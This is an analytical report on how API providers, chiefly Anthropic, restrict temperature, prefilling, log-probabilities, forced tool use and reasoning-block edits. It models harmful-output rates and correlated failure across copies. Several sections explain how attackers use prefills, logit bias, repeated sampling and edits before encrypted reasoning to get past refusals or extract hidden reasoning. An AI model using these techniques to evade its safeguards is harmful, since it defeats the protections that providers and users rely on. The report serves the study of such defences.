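# API limits on temperature, prefilling and log-probabilities as a safety measure

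## Temperature, log-probabilities, prefilling, and who sets them

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends a request, and the company runs the model on its own servers and sends back text. The request contains a prompt and can also include settings. Some settings change how random the choice of words is, and another makes the API return the probabilities behind the words. Some models also let the customer write the opening of the answer. The provider decides which of these options customers may use. Anthropic, for example, has withdrawn several of them on its newer models.

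Whether API limits on temperature, prefilling and log-probabilities make anyone safer depends on whether they reduce how often a model produces something harmful, or how likely many copies of it are to do so together. These limits can't apply to the many models that anyone can download. The reason someone might restrict temperature for safety depends on how a model turns a prompt into text.

### One request, token by token

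A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user's question usually comes after a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the provider, and the two together form the context. From that context the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Then a decoding rule, which is ordinary code outside the neural network, picks one token and appends it to the context, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. This repeats until the rule picks a special token that marks the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit.

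The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the loop with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In its example, a model simplified to a four-word vocabulary gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" a probability of 0.33. The decoding rule determines which word appears.

In another of their examples, a user asks how to embezzle money. One possible answer opens by pointing out that embezzling is a felony, and another opens with "Start by creating fake expense reports". In the last stage of training, developers show the model pairs like this one and push it towards the answer they prefer. This makes the bad answer rarer but not impossible, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

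Suppose, using invented numbers, that after this training the first token of the answer is "Embezzling" with probability 0.90 and "Start" with probability 0.06, and that all other tokens share the remaining 0.04. The first token strongly affects the rest of the answer. If "Start" is sampled, it joins the context, and the model computes every later probability as a continuation of an answer that begins with "Start".

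### Settings that change the draw

The simplest rule is to draw each token with the probability the model gave it. In the example, six answers in a hundred would then open with "Start". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so every answer would open with "Embezzling". Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy decoding is deterministic, meaning the same model with the same context always yields the same string. They add that people seldom use it with large models because it produces generic and repetitive text.

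Temperature is a number by which the software divides every score before softmax. At 1, nothing changes. Below 1, the gaps between scores widen and the most likely token gains probability while the rest lose it overall. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Above 1, the gaps shrink and unlikely tokens gain probability. In the four-word example, "all" goes from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.95 at 0.1, and at 10 it drops to 0.27, barely ahead of the others. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives a range of 0 to 2 and a default of 1. For the would-be embezzler, a low temperature makes "Start" rarer and a high one makes it more common, but only because the refusal was the most likely opening to begin with. If the harmful opening had been the most likely token, a low temperature would have made it nearly certain.

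Top-k and top-p address a different problem, the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary that make no sense at a given point. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to derail a text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) attributes the gibberish produced by sampling directly from the probabilities of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to this "unreliable tail". In one sample, a news story about unicorns in the Andes drifted into "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a remark about lunch.

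Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the others, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Holtzman and colleagues argued that no single k suits every position, because sometimes hundreds of next words would be reasonable and sometimes only one would. They proposed top-p, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability. With p at 0.8, the set contains only "Embezzling", so "Start" can never appear. With p at 0.95, it contains both, and the rescaling raises the probability of "Start" slightly, from 0.06 to 0.0625. Either method therefore removes a harmful opening completely or makes it a little more likely, depending on whether its token is kept. Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p to improve prose, not safety.

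Logit bias is a blunter tool. It lets the customer add a number to the scores of chosen tokens before sampling. OpenAI accepts values from -100 to 100 and notes that -100 should ban a token and 100 should make the model select only that token. If a customer bans "Embezzling", which had 90% of the original probability, the chance of "Start" rises from 6% to 60%. The model might still refuse in different words, but one line in the request has made an unlikely opening the most likely one.

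The random seed does not affect the probabilities. Computers generate "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting number, so the same seed should reproduce the same draws. OpenAI says that it makes a best effort at this but does not guarantee it, that changes on its servers may affect the result, and that the seed setting is now deprecated.

### Reading the probabilities, and writing the opening

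A log-probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token. Requesting logprobs adds information to the reply without changing the text. OpenAI's API can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position in the answer, with their log-probabilities. In the embezzlement example, the customer would see about -0.11 next to "Embezzling" and about -2.81 next to "Start", and could convert the second figure to 6 percent. Without log-probabilities, the only way to estimate that 6 percent is to send the same request many times and count. Counting is slow and expensive for a harmful opening that appears once in a million answers, though a token that rare may also fall outside the 20 that OpenAI reports. Log-probabilities can help a person check a model for rare failures, and can also help a person adjusting a prompt see whether the last change made the harmful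 answer more likely.

Prefilling changes the context but not the decoding rule. A chat request is a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the user or the assistant, and the user's message normally comes last. Some models also allow the last message to be the assistant's. On these models, according to Anthropic's API reference, *Create a Message*, the answer continues immediately from where that message stops. The page gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with the answer already begun as "The best answer is (", so the model has little left to do except supply a letter.

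Developers have had good reasons to prefill responses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, recommended an opening curly bracket to make the model skip pleasantries and go straight to machine-readable output, and a character's name in square brackets to keep a role-play on track. The same mechanism works for the embezzler. A user who prefills "Start by" skips the draw in which the model had a 90 percent chance of opening with the refusal. Those two words become part of the context, and the model chooses only what follows them. It may still refuse a sentence later, and how often models do so is an empirical question.

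### Who controls the settings

Customers of a closed API, where the company keeps the model's parameters (its weights) to itself, can change these settings only if the provider allows it. The provider can leave a setting out, as OpenAI does with top-k, limit its range, or accept it on one model and reject it on another. OpenAI warns that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, that model returns an error if a request contains sampling settings or a prefill, although Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 imply that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a customer's own temperature, top-p and top-k.

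A provider that doesn't let customers set the temperature must still choose one itself, because some rule has to pick the next token. Its choice then applies even to customers who would have picked a different value. That choice isn't necessarily cautious, and customers may have no way to tell whether it is.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with adequate hardware can run it with whatever decoding code they like. Students in a Carnegie Mellon University course (CMU, 2025) learn to set top-k, top-p or temperature in a single line of Python. A model running on the user's own machine also returns scores for the entire vocabulary at every position, as Machine Learning Mastery's programming tutorial *Decoding Strategies and Output Control* demonstrates with a small model, so the user is not limited to the top 20. Users can prefill the answer too, because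 they supply the whole context, including any part of the answer they want to write, and the model continues from there. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can impose its own limits, but a customer who dislikes those limits can switch hosts or download the model.

The provider of a closed model holds its weights, so it has all of these controls. It can use them for its own testing or give them to selected outsiders while denying them to everyone else.

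### How often, and how many at once

The harmful-output rate is the share of samples that are harmful, measured on a stated set of prompts at stated settings. The same model can have a negligible rate on office correspondence and a high rate on questions about fraud, and changing the temperature can change either rate.

A harmful-output rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. Two services could each have a rate of 6 percent over the same hundred prompts. On the first, every prompt has a 6 percent chance of producing a harmful answer each time someone sends it. On the second, six of the prompts always produce a harmful answer and the other ninety-four never do. If someone picks one of the hundred prompts at random and sends it to a thousand copies of the model, about sixty copies will fail on the first service, whichever prompt it was. On the second, there is a 94 percent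 chance that none will fail and a 6 percent chance that all thousand will.

The correlation between copies captures this difference. It measures how much more often two copies given the same input both fail than they would if their failures were independent. For the first service it is zero, and for the second it is as high as it can be. Greedy decoding pushes a model towards the second pattern, because copies that all produce the same string from the same context must succeed or fail together. A shared random seed would have the same effect if it worked perfectly. However, two companies rarely send a model exactly the same text, and copies that behave identically on identical inputs may behave differently on similar ones.

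When one person uses one copy of a model, the failure rate is most of what matters. When thousands of organisations use the same model at once to draft contracts, answer patients and run commands on servers, it also matters whether the copies fail together. Scattered failures leave most copies working, and a second copy that reviews the first one's work has a fair chance of catching the mistake. If failures are correlated, the reviewer may well share the fault, and many organisations can be affected at the same time. Correlated failures are easier to find in testing, because a failure that occurs every time will show up the first time a tester tries the right prompt, whereas one that occurs once in ten thousand draws can survive a great deal of testing. A low rate and a low correlation are both worth having, but a setting that improves one may worsen the other.

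### Looking for a harmful answer, or running into one

Some users want harmful answers. A malicious user chooses the prompt, tries every setting the provider leaves open, discards the refusals and keeps the one answer that works. OpenAI lets a single request ask for as many as 128 answers. If each independently had a 6 percent chance of opening with "Start", the chance that none did would be less than one in two thousand. The relevant measure for this user is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. An average over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to it. Correlation between copies mostly just makes the attacker's work easier, because a trick that works reliably on one copy will work on the next.

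In an ordinary deployment, nobody is searching for harmful answers. The firm chooses settings that make the product read well or keep its output consistent, customers write their usual inputs, and harmful answers occur by chance. The rate of harmful answers to everyday prompts matters here because it is multiplied by a very large number of requests, and the correlation matters too.

The same restriction can affect attackers and ordinary businesses quite differently. A ban on prefilling takes a tool from the attacker but makes no difference to a business that never used it. A fixed temperature stops an attacker from choosing a favourable one, but they can still rephrase the request and try again. For the ordinary business, it changes both the rate and the correlation, and the direction of the change depends on the temperature the provider picked and on what the model was already likely to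 write.

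## What API providers have restricted and the reasons they gave

In January 2025 Anthropic began to let customers prefill an answer even when the model was using tools, which are functions, such as a database lookup, that the model can call. Just over a year later it launched a model that rejected all prefills. By the end of 2026 its newest models also rejected custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the dates of most of these changes and the reasons for a few of them.

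Other companies accept different settings. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes sample code that sets the temperature to 0 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Google allowed customers to choose greedy decoding on that model, though the sample doesn't show whether Google's later models allow it. Anthropic's reasons don't explain what OpenAI, Google or other companies allow.

### Anthropic's changes by date

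The first limits were mild. In May 2025 Anthropic lowered the default top-p on all its models from 0.999 to 0.99, so sampling could discard up to 1 percent of the probability at each token instead of up to 0.1 percent. Anthropic wanted better answers and fewer errors in tool use, and it told customers how to restore the old value. Claude Opus 4.1, launched in August 2025, accepted either a temperature or a top-p in a request but not both. Anthropic applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

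The table lists the main changes up to December 2026. The last column gives the reason Anthropic published in its release notes or in its help article on reasoning blocks. These blocks are encrypted records of a model's reasoning that the API returns with an answer.

| Date | Anthropic model or software | Change | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | All models | Default top-p lowered to 0.99; customers can change it back | Product quality |
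| 22 May 2025 | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reasoning returned as a summary, with the full text encrypted | Distillation (given later) |
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | No temperature and top-p in the same request | None |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | No prefilling | None |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | No non-default temperature, top-p or top-k | None |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Same sampling rule as Opus 4.7 | None |
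| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | No prefilling | None |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | New refusal category for attempts to extract reasoning | Terms of service on copying the model |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | No non-default temperature, top-p or top-k | None |
| 20 August 2026 | Python SDK 1.0 | Temperature, top-p and top-k removed from the library | Removal of "long-deprecated" features |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | No forced tool use | None |
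| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | New accounts can't edit the text before a reasoning block | Distillation |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Forced-tool and editing rules as on Fable 5.1 | None for tools; distillation for edits |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | Same two rules; reasoning blocks also tied to one account | None for tools; distillation and privacy for blocks |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | No prefilling or custom sampling settings; editing rule for new accounts | None for the settings; distillation for edits |
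| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Editing rule extended to every account | Distillation |

Anthropic's release note for Opus 4.7 mentioned breaking changes and sent developers to a migration guide, but didn't spell out the sampling rule. Six weeks later, when it launched Opus 4.8, Anthropic said that the model rejects non-default temperature, top-p and top-k values, the "same as on Claude Opus 4.7". Claude Opus 5, released in July, also restricts prefilling and sampling, since Anthropic describes the restrictions on Fable 5 as carried over unchanged from Opus 5. Log-probabilities don't appear among the changes Anthropic recorded between October 2024 and November 2026.

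What happens when a customer uses a forbidden setting can depend on where they buy access to the model. Anthropic's own API returns an error, while OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, ignores the sampling settings on Opus 4.7 and runs the request anyway. A developer who asks for a temperature of zero through OpenRouter therefore gets an answer produced at some other temperature and may not notice. For evaluators this is worse than an error, because they could mislabel their results as "temperature 0".

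Anthropic removed temperature and related settings from the methods of its Python SDK, the library with which Python programmers call the API, but the API went on accepting them for some older models, such as Sonnet 4.6. There are fewer of these models each year because Anthropic retires old models. It withdrew Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and it scheduled Sonnet 4.5 to follow on 30 November. Researchers can apply through its External Researcher Access Program for continued access to the models it withdrew in June and August.

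### Restrictions without a published reason

Anthropic's release note on Opus 4.6 states in one sentence that the model doesn't support prefilling, and gives no reason. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, in its opening list of settings, recommends using system prompt instructions instead, also without giving a reason. Instructions give developers less control than prefilling. Telling the model to begin its answer with an opening curly bracket makes the bracket very likely, while prefilling the bracket guarantees it.

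Anthropic's structured outputs feature, which guarantees that an answer follows a format the customer has defined, came out of beta on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6. Having another way to get machine-readable output may have made prefilling seem dispensable, although Anthropic doesn't give this as the reason. But organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs on Fable 5.2, so Anthropic tells them to validate the output in their own code.

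Anthropic may also have restricted prefilling because it conflicts with reasoning. If the customer has already written the start of the answer, the model has no obvious place to reason before answering. This would fit Fable 5.2, which reasons adaptively on every request and doesn't let customers turn reasoning off. It fits Opus 5 less well, because Anthropic lists the same restriction for both models even though Opus 5 customers could turn reasoning off at all but the two highest levels of effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks. A conflict with reasoning could have contributed to the decision, but it can't be the whole explanation unless Anthropic preferred one rule for both cases.

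Anthropic's release notes do not give safety as a reason for refusing prefills. A safety motive is plausible, because a prefill lets an attacker skip the moment at which the model would have refused, and people outside the company have argued publicly over whether providers should disable it. Anthropic does document other measures in the same products as protections against misuse. When it launched Fable 5, it described safety classifiers, separate systems that check requests and answers and can stop a response. It also restricts Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, to organisations that pass its verification programmes. Refusing prefills may protect against misuse too, but that effect would be weak evidence of why the company did it.

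In February 2025, Anthropic changed the default temperature in its web console from 0 to 1 to match the API's default. Assuming the API default is still 1, a ban on non-default values blocks low temperatures as well as high ones. Developers can no longer set the temperature to zero for more consistent answers or raise it for stranger ones. If Anthropic had been worried only about what a model writes at very high temperatures, it could have set a maximum instead.

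Sampling settings also affect Anthropic's text watermark, a hidden mark that identifies text as Claude's. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6 would carry the watermark, except that Sonnet 4.6 text might not be marked if the request used a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. A provider that wants to mark every answer therefore has a practical reason to restrict those settings. But Anthropic began rejecting them on Opus 4.7 in April, extended the watermark to that model only in November, and hasn't connected the two decisions in its release notes, so it's unclear whether the watermark was a reason for the restriction.

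Forced tool use is similar to prefilling because it also lets the customer decide how the model's turn begins. Normally the model chooses whether to answer in words or call a tool, but a customer could require it to call any tool or a specific one. Anthropic removed this option in Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends leaving the choice to the model and describing in the prompt when the tool applies. Always-on reasoning doesn't fully explain the change, since Fable 5 also reasoned on every request but accepted forced tool calls.

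Anthropic's release notes alone don't show why it refuses prefills, custom sampling settings or forced tool use. It might have explained any of these decisions at greater length elsewhere, for example in its separate launch pages for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### Why Anthropic ties reasoning to a conversation

Anthropic has been much more open about the rule it calls preserved thinking, which governs how customers may reuse a model's reasoning. In the subtitle of its help article *Preserved thinking*, it gives the reason as protection against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The rule developed from earlier limits on who could read the reasoning.

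Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, could show its reasoning step by step. Starting with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May, the API by default returned a summary of the reasoning, along with the full version in encrypted form. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning to keep distillers from collecting it. A student model trained on the full reasoning for a hard mathematics problem can learn from the false starts, checks and intermediate steps as well as the answer.

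The encryption had a weak point because the model must read its earlier reasoning to continue a task. The API doesn't normally keep a conversation between requests, so the customer's program sends everything again at each turn, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions, all earlier messages and the encrypted reasoning blocks. Anthropic's servers decrypt the blocks so that the model can read them. The customer can't read a block but controls all the text around it. Anthropic explains that a user could change the text before a block to get Claude to print the hidden reasoning in its visible answer.

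The new check prevents the model from reading old reasoning under new instructions. It compares each returned reasoning block with the text that originally preceded it. If the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed, the API rejects the request, and resending it produces the same error. The customer can either undo the edit or choose a setting that removes the affected blocks, which makes the model answer without seeing that reasoning.

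Anthropic also limits which models can read a reasoning block. On its own API, Fable 5.2 can read the reasoning of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and other models, but only Mythos 5.2 can read the reasoning of Fable 5.2. A conversation therefore keeps its reasoning when it switches to Fable 5.2 but loses that reasoning when it switches back. Anthropic describes such limits as a defence against moving sessions from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Without them, a distiller could collect encrypted reasoning from the strongest model and then look for a weaker one that was easier to prompt to print it.

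On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a reasoning block also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. Anthropic gives privacy as an additional reason for this limit. A customer who shares a transcript can't see what its encrypted blocks contain, and the blocks might include private information that a stranger could try to extract. The limit also makes it harder for a distiller whose account Anthropic has banned to open a new account and continue with the stored transcripts.

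Anthropic first applied the editing rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them. Older accounts could still edit on Fable 5.1 unless they opted in to the rule. In November, Anthropic applied the rule to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule also covers accounts on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so customers can't avoid it by buying the same model there.

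Developers have ordinary reasons to edit a conversation. A program that has worked on a task for hours may replace the oldest messages with a summary to save space (compaction). Other programs insert reminders into earlier messages or change the list of tools halfway through. Anthropic acknowledges these uses as legitimate and offers substitutes, including a compaction service on its own servers and a way to add or remove tools without editing earlier turns. It intends removing the blocks only as a temporary fix, because this can make the model generate considerably more text, which the customer pays for. Developers can keep most of these functions, but they have to rebuild part of their software to use Anthropic's versions.

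### The argument that distillation removes the safeguards

Besides citing its terms of service, Anthropic defends preserved thinking by arguing that a system trained on Claude's reasoning can gain capabilities it wouldn't otherwise have, without also gaining the safeguards Anthropic built to prevent misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

This is plausible given where those safeguards are. Anthropic's safety classifiers and its systems for banning accounts and verifying customers run on its servers, outside the model, so they can't pass into another model through a transcript. A student model could learn Claude's trained habit of refusing certain requests from examples of refusals, but the distiller chooses the examples. Someone who wants a model that is good at programming will collect solutions to programming problems and has no need to include conversations in which Claude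 declined to help. The student may then write better attack code than it did before and be no more inclined to refuse.

The size of this effect is harder to judge. In the article, Anthropic describes distillation as often industrial in scale, with campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. It doesn't estimate how much capability a student model gains from the reasoning compared with the visible answers, which distillers can still collect, or report how much the new check has reduced distillation. How much the safeguards matter also depends on whether the distiller adds protections to the finished model and on which models of similar ability are already available without protections.

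Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep competitors from training on its models' reasoning. A company that cared only about market share would want much the same rule, so the rule can't show how much safety mattered in the decision. Anthropic has published an argument that protection against distillation also serves safety, which is more than it has published for prefilling or temperature. That argument should be assessed on its merits, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

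Any safety benefit would come from the models that other people train. The check isn't designed to reduce how often Claude gives harmful answers. A user who wants a harmful answer but doesn't need Claude's reasoning can still rewrite the earlier conversation, have the API remove the old reasoning blocks and send the edited version. Anthropic's classifiers may stop the reply, or the model may refuse, but the check won't block the request.

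## How decoding settings change the rate and the correlation of harmful outputs

Some effects of Anthropic's fixed temperature on harmful outputs can be calculated with two formulas if we treat the model as making a single choice between complying and refusing. Real models choose thousands of tokens in a row, which changes some of the results.

### What temperature does to a probability

Softmax makes a token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Dividing the score by the temperature T therefore has the same effect as raising the probability p to the power 1/T and then rescaling, so that the results add up to one again:

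probability at temperature T = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses it. Its odds of complying are the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing, and the odds at temperature T are the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. A 1 percent chance of complying at T = 1 means odds of 1 to 99. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the odds fall to 1 to 9,801, a probability of about 0.01 percent. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, so the odds rise to about 1 to 10, a probability of 9.1 percent. A 60 percent chance moves the other way, rising to 69 percent at T = 0.5 and falling to 55 percent at T = 2.

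As T approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit. Odds below one approach zero and odds above one grow without bound, so the more likely outcome becomes certain. Raising T moves both probabilities towards 50 percent. No temperature moves either probability across 50 percent, so a model that is more likely to comply than to refuse at T = 1 is more likely to comply at every other temperature too.

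### How often two copies fail together

Now send one prompt to two copies of the model. If the prompt's harm probability is p and each copy draws its own random numbers, both fail with probability p². Some prompts are riskier than others, so p varies, and its mean over prompts, m, is the harmful-output rate. With independent failures, both copies would fail m² of the time. In fact they both fail as often as the average of p², which exceeds m² by the variance of p. Dividing that excess by m(1 − m), the largest variance possible for the given mean, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

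correlation between copies = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

The correlation is 0 if every prompt is equally risky, and 1 if each prompt produces harm either every time or never.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) examined a proposal to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, in the hope that they would fail independently. It showed that two randomly chosen programs fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard. The excess is the variance, across inputs, of the share of programs that fail on each input. The same algebra applies to copies of a language model, except that the randomness comes from sampling instead of from who wrote the program.

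*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) and *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) both give this formula for repeated answers from one language model. Both papers focus on correct answers, but the formula applies equally well to harmful ones. Liu also splits the total variance, m(1 − m), into the variance between prompts and the randomness that remains on each prompt, which is the average of p(1 − p). Setting the temperature to zero eliminates the second part, barring exact ties. Any remaining variance is between prompts, so the correlation is 1.

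All this assumes that copies given the same prompt are independent of each other. Liu warns that shared state on the server, feedback between calls or linked random numbers could break this assumption. Bay and Yearick tested it on a small Llama model's answers to 500 maths problems, sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Across five sessions, the leftover correlation on a given problem was only about 0.0007, which suggests that the assumption is safe for ordinary sampling.

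### A hundred copies with the same prompt

In this invented example, a model sampled at temperature 1 has a 1 percent chance of producing harm on 99 percent of prompts and a 60 percent chance on the other 1 percent. Someone picks a prompt at random and sends it to 100 copies of the model.

| Setting | Harmful-output rate | Correlation between copies | At least one copy fails | At least half fail | All fail |
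|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T near 0 | 1.0% | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.70% | 0.68 | 2.0% | 1.0% | Negligible |
| T = 1 | 1.59% | 0.22 | 63.8% | 0.98% | Negligible |
| T = 2 | 9.6% | 0.024 | Over 99.9% | 0.87% | Negligible |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.60% | 0.60 | 1.0% | 0.98% | Negligible |

At T = 1 the rate m is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.0159. The average of p² is 0.003699. Subtracting m² leaves a variance of 0.003446, and dividing by m(1 − m), about 0.01565, gives a correlation of 0.22. On an ordinary prompt, the probability that none of the 100 copies produces a harmful output is 0.99 to the power 100, about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one failure is high even though the rate is low.

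The rate of harmful outputs is lowest at a temperature of about 0.55. It rises again as the temperature approaches zero, because prompts with a 60 percent chance of failure become certain to fail. Top-p at 0.95 gives a slightly lower rate than any temperature here. It removes the harmful option on ordinary prompts, where refusal alone already has 99 percent of the probability, and doesn't change the risky prompts.

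The chance that at least half the copies fail hardly changes in any row. A fall in correlation from 1 to 0.22 therefore gives little protection against mass failure, and on a risky prompt about 60 of the 100 copies still fail at T = 1. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failure, since the chance of failing together varies with the input. Similarly, *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) found that 67 different models were all wrong at once on maths problems about 2.5 times as often as a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted.

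The two groups of prompts are a simplification, but one with some empirical support. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) measured jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) over 100 draws per request and found some requests that succeeded on nearly every draw and a long tail that rarely did. However, those were attack prompts, and everyday traffic could contain far fewer risky prompts, or risky prompts of a different kind.

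### Trying more than once

If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a prompt with a 1 percent chance at T = 1, an attacker needs about 230 tries to have a 90 percent chance of success at that temperature, but only 25 at T = 2. A single request for 128 answers, which OpenAI allows, would succeed 72 percent of the time at T = 1. Near T = 0, repeating the prompt does not help, and the attacker has to change the wording.

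Bay and Yearick prove that when prompts differ in risk, putting the average rate m into this formula gives only an upper bound. In the example, the formula gives 80 percent for 100 tries at T = 1, where the true figure is 63.8 percent, and 63 percent near T = 0, where the true figure is 1 percent. For the same reason, a tester learns little from repeating a prompt. They calculate that even endless repeats of one prompt are only as useful for estimating the average rate as 1/correlation independent samples at most, or about 4.5 samples at T = 1 and just one near T = 0. A fixed testing budget is therefore usually better spent on more prompts than on repeats.

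The effect is large enough to reverse the ranking of real attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. On a single try, adding computer-generated suffixes to the request worked better than randomly altering its letters. By the fifteenth try, altering letters had succeeded on more requests, and after a thousand tries it had succeeded on 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for the suffixes. The formula would predict this if the suffixes worked very reliably on some requests and hardly ever on others.

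Feng and colleagues describe the spread of risk across requests with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For common attacks, they often found one parameter below 1 and the other below 2. Bay and Yearick show that the correlation for such a curve is 1/(α + β + 1), so it would be above 0.25 for these attacks. Neither paper reports that figure. It also isn't purely a correlation between copies with identical prompts, because the attacks varied the wording as well as the sampling.

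A large n also magnifies mistakes in judging the answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed every time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The figure fell to 50 percent when another model judged the answers, and to 42 percent in an informal manual review. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers will probably flag at least one of 100 such answers. Still, the manual review suggests that some of the harm was real, and that a single refusal is poor evidence that p is zero.

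### Prefilling removes the refusal branch

The probability that a prompt leads to a harmful response is the average of the probability of harm after each possible opening, weighted by how likely the model is to write that opening. When a customer prefills the opening, only the probability of harm after that opening matters.

In the embezzlement example, the model opened with "Start" 6 percent of the time. Suppose that 90 percent of answers beginning "Start by" are harmful and that no other opening leads to harm. The probability of harm is then 5.4 percent without a prefill and 90 percent for every copy prefilled with "Start by". Experiments show that the actual probability after a prefill varies considerably between models, but the prefill always removes the model's chance to refuse at the first token.

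Correlation between copies is a poor measure of this kind of failure because it excludes the joint failures expected from the failure rate alone. If the prefill gave every prompt the same 90 percent chance of a harmful output, the correlation would be zero, but 90 copies in 100 would fail on average.

A prefill affects only the requests that contain it. An attacker who writes one doesn't make anyone else's copy less safe, but a developer who builds one into an application sends it to every copy the application uses. The developer's prefill would normally be something harmless, such as a curly bracket, but even this skips the point where the model might have started with a refusal. Banning prefills restores that point, but it can't reduce the probability of harm below the model's baseline of 5.4 percent.

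### Fixing the temperature at 1

Under a fixed temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Customers can't flatten these probabilities by raising the temperature, which in the example would increase the rate of harmful outputs from 1.59 to 9.6 percent. They also can't use greedy decoding to make all their copies respond identically to the same prompt. The fixed temperature doesn't prevent failures that are already likely at T = 1, including those on prompts where the model fails 60 percent of the time.

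Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the harm adds up. If each failure does separate damage, the rate is what matters, and a temperature of 0.5 would more than halve it. If a single failure is enough for disaster, near-greedy decoding is far better, with a 1 percent chance of disaster compared with 63.8 percent at temperature 1. Fixing the temperature at 1 is clearly better only if disaster requires nearly every copy to fail at once. If it requires half of them to fail, the setting makes almost no difference.

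Capping temperature at 1 would have prevented the flattening of the output distribution just as well as fixing it at one value. At least in this simple model, the best safety argument for a fixed value is therefore that it prevents lockstep failures, where repeated runs of the same prompt all fail together. This argument is narrow, and lockstep failures are easier to find in testing.

Customers can also partly undo the restriction. A customer who needs a yes-or-no decision can send the same request three times and take the majority answer. The chance of a harmful answer then falls to 0.03 percent on the ordinary prompts but rises to 65 percent on the risky ones. The overall rate drops from 1.59 to 0.68 percent, about what a temperature of 0.5 would achieve, at three times the price. With more votes, the result approaches that of greedy decoding, on the risky prompts too. An attacker who can't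 use T = 2 can likewise buy more samples, about nine times as many on an ordinary prompt, so the ban mostly raises the price for both rather than stopping them.

The example simplifies the settings a provider fixes, because T = 1 doesn't necessarily mean plain sampling. If Anthropic's default top-p of 0.99 still applies to the models that reject other values, it would remove some rare harmful openings, especially where many different openings each have a tiny probability, but it wouldn't remove the likely ones.

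### One setting for everyone, or many

If a provider fixes the temperature, all its customers use the same value, which could make their copies of the model more correlated than if each customer chose its own. This can be checked with the same formula by averaging p over the settings in use.

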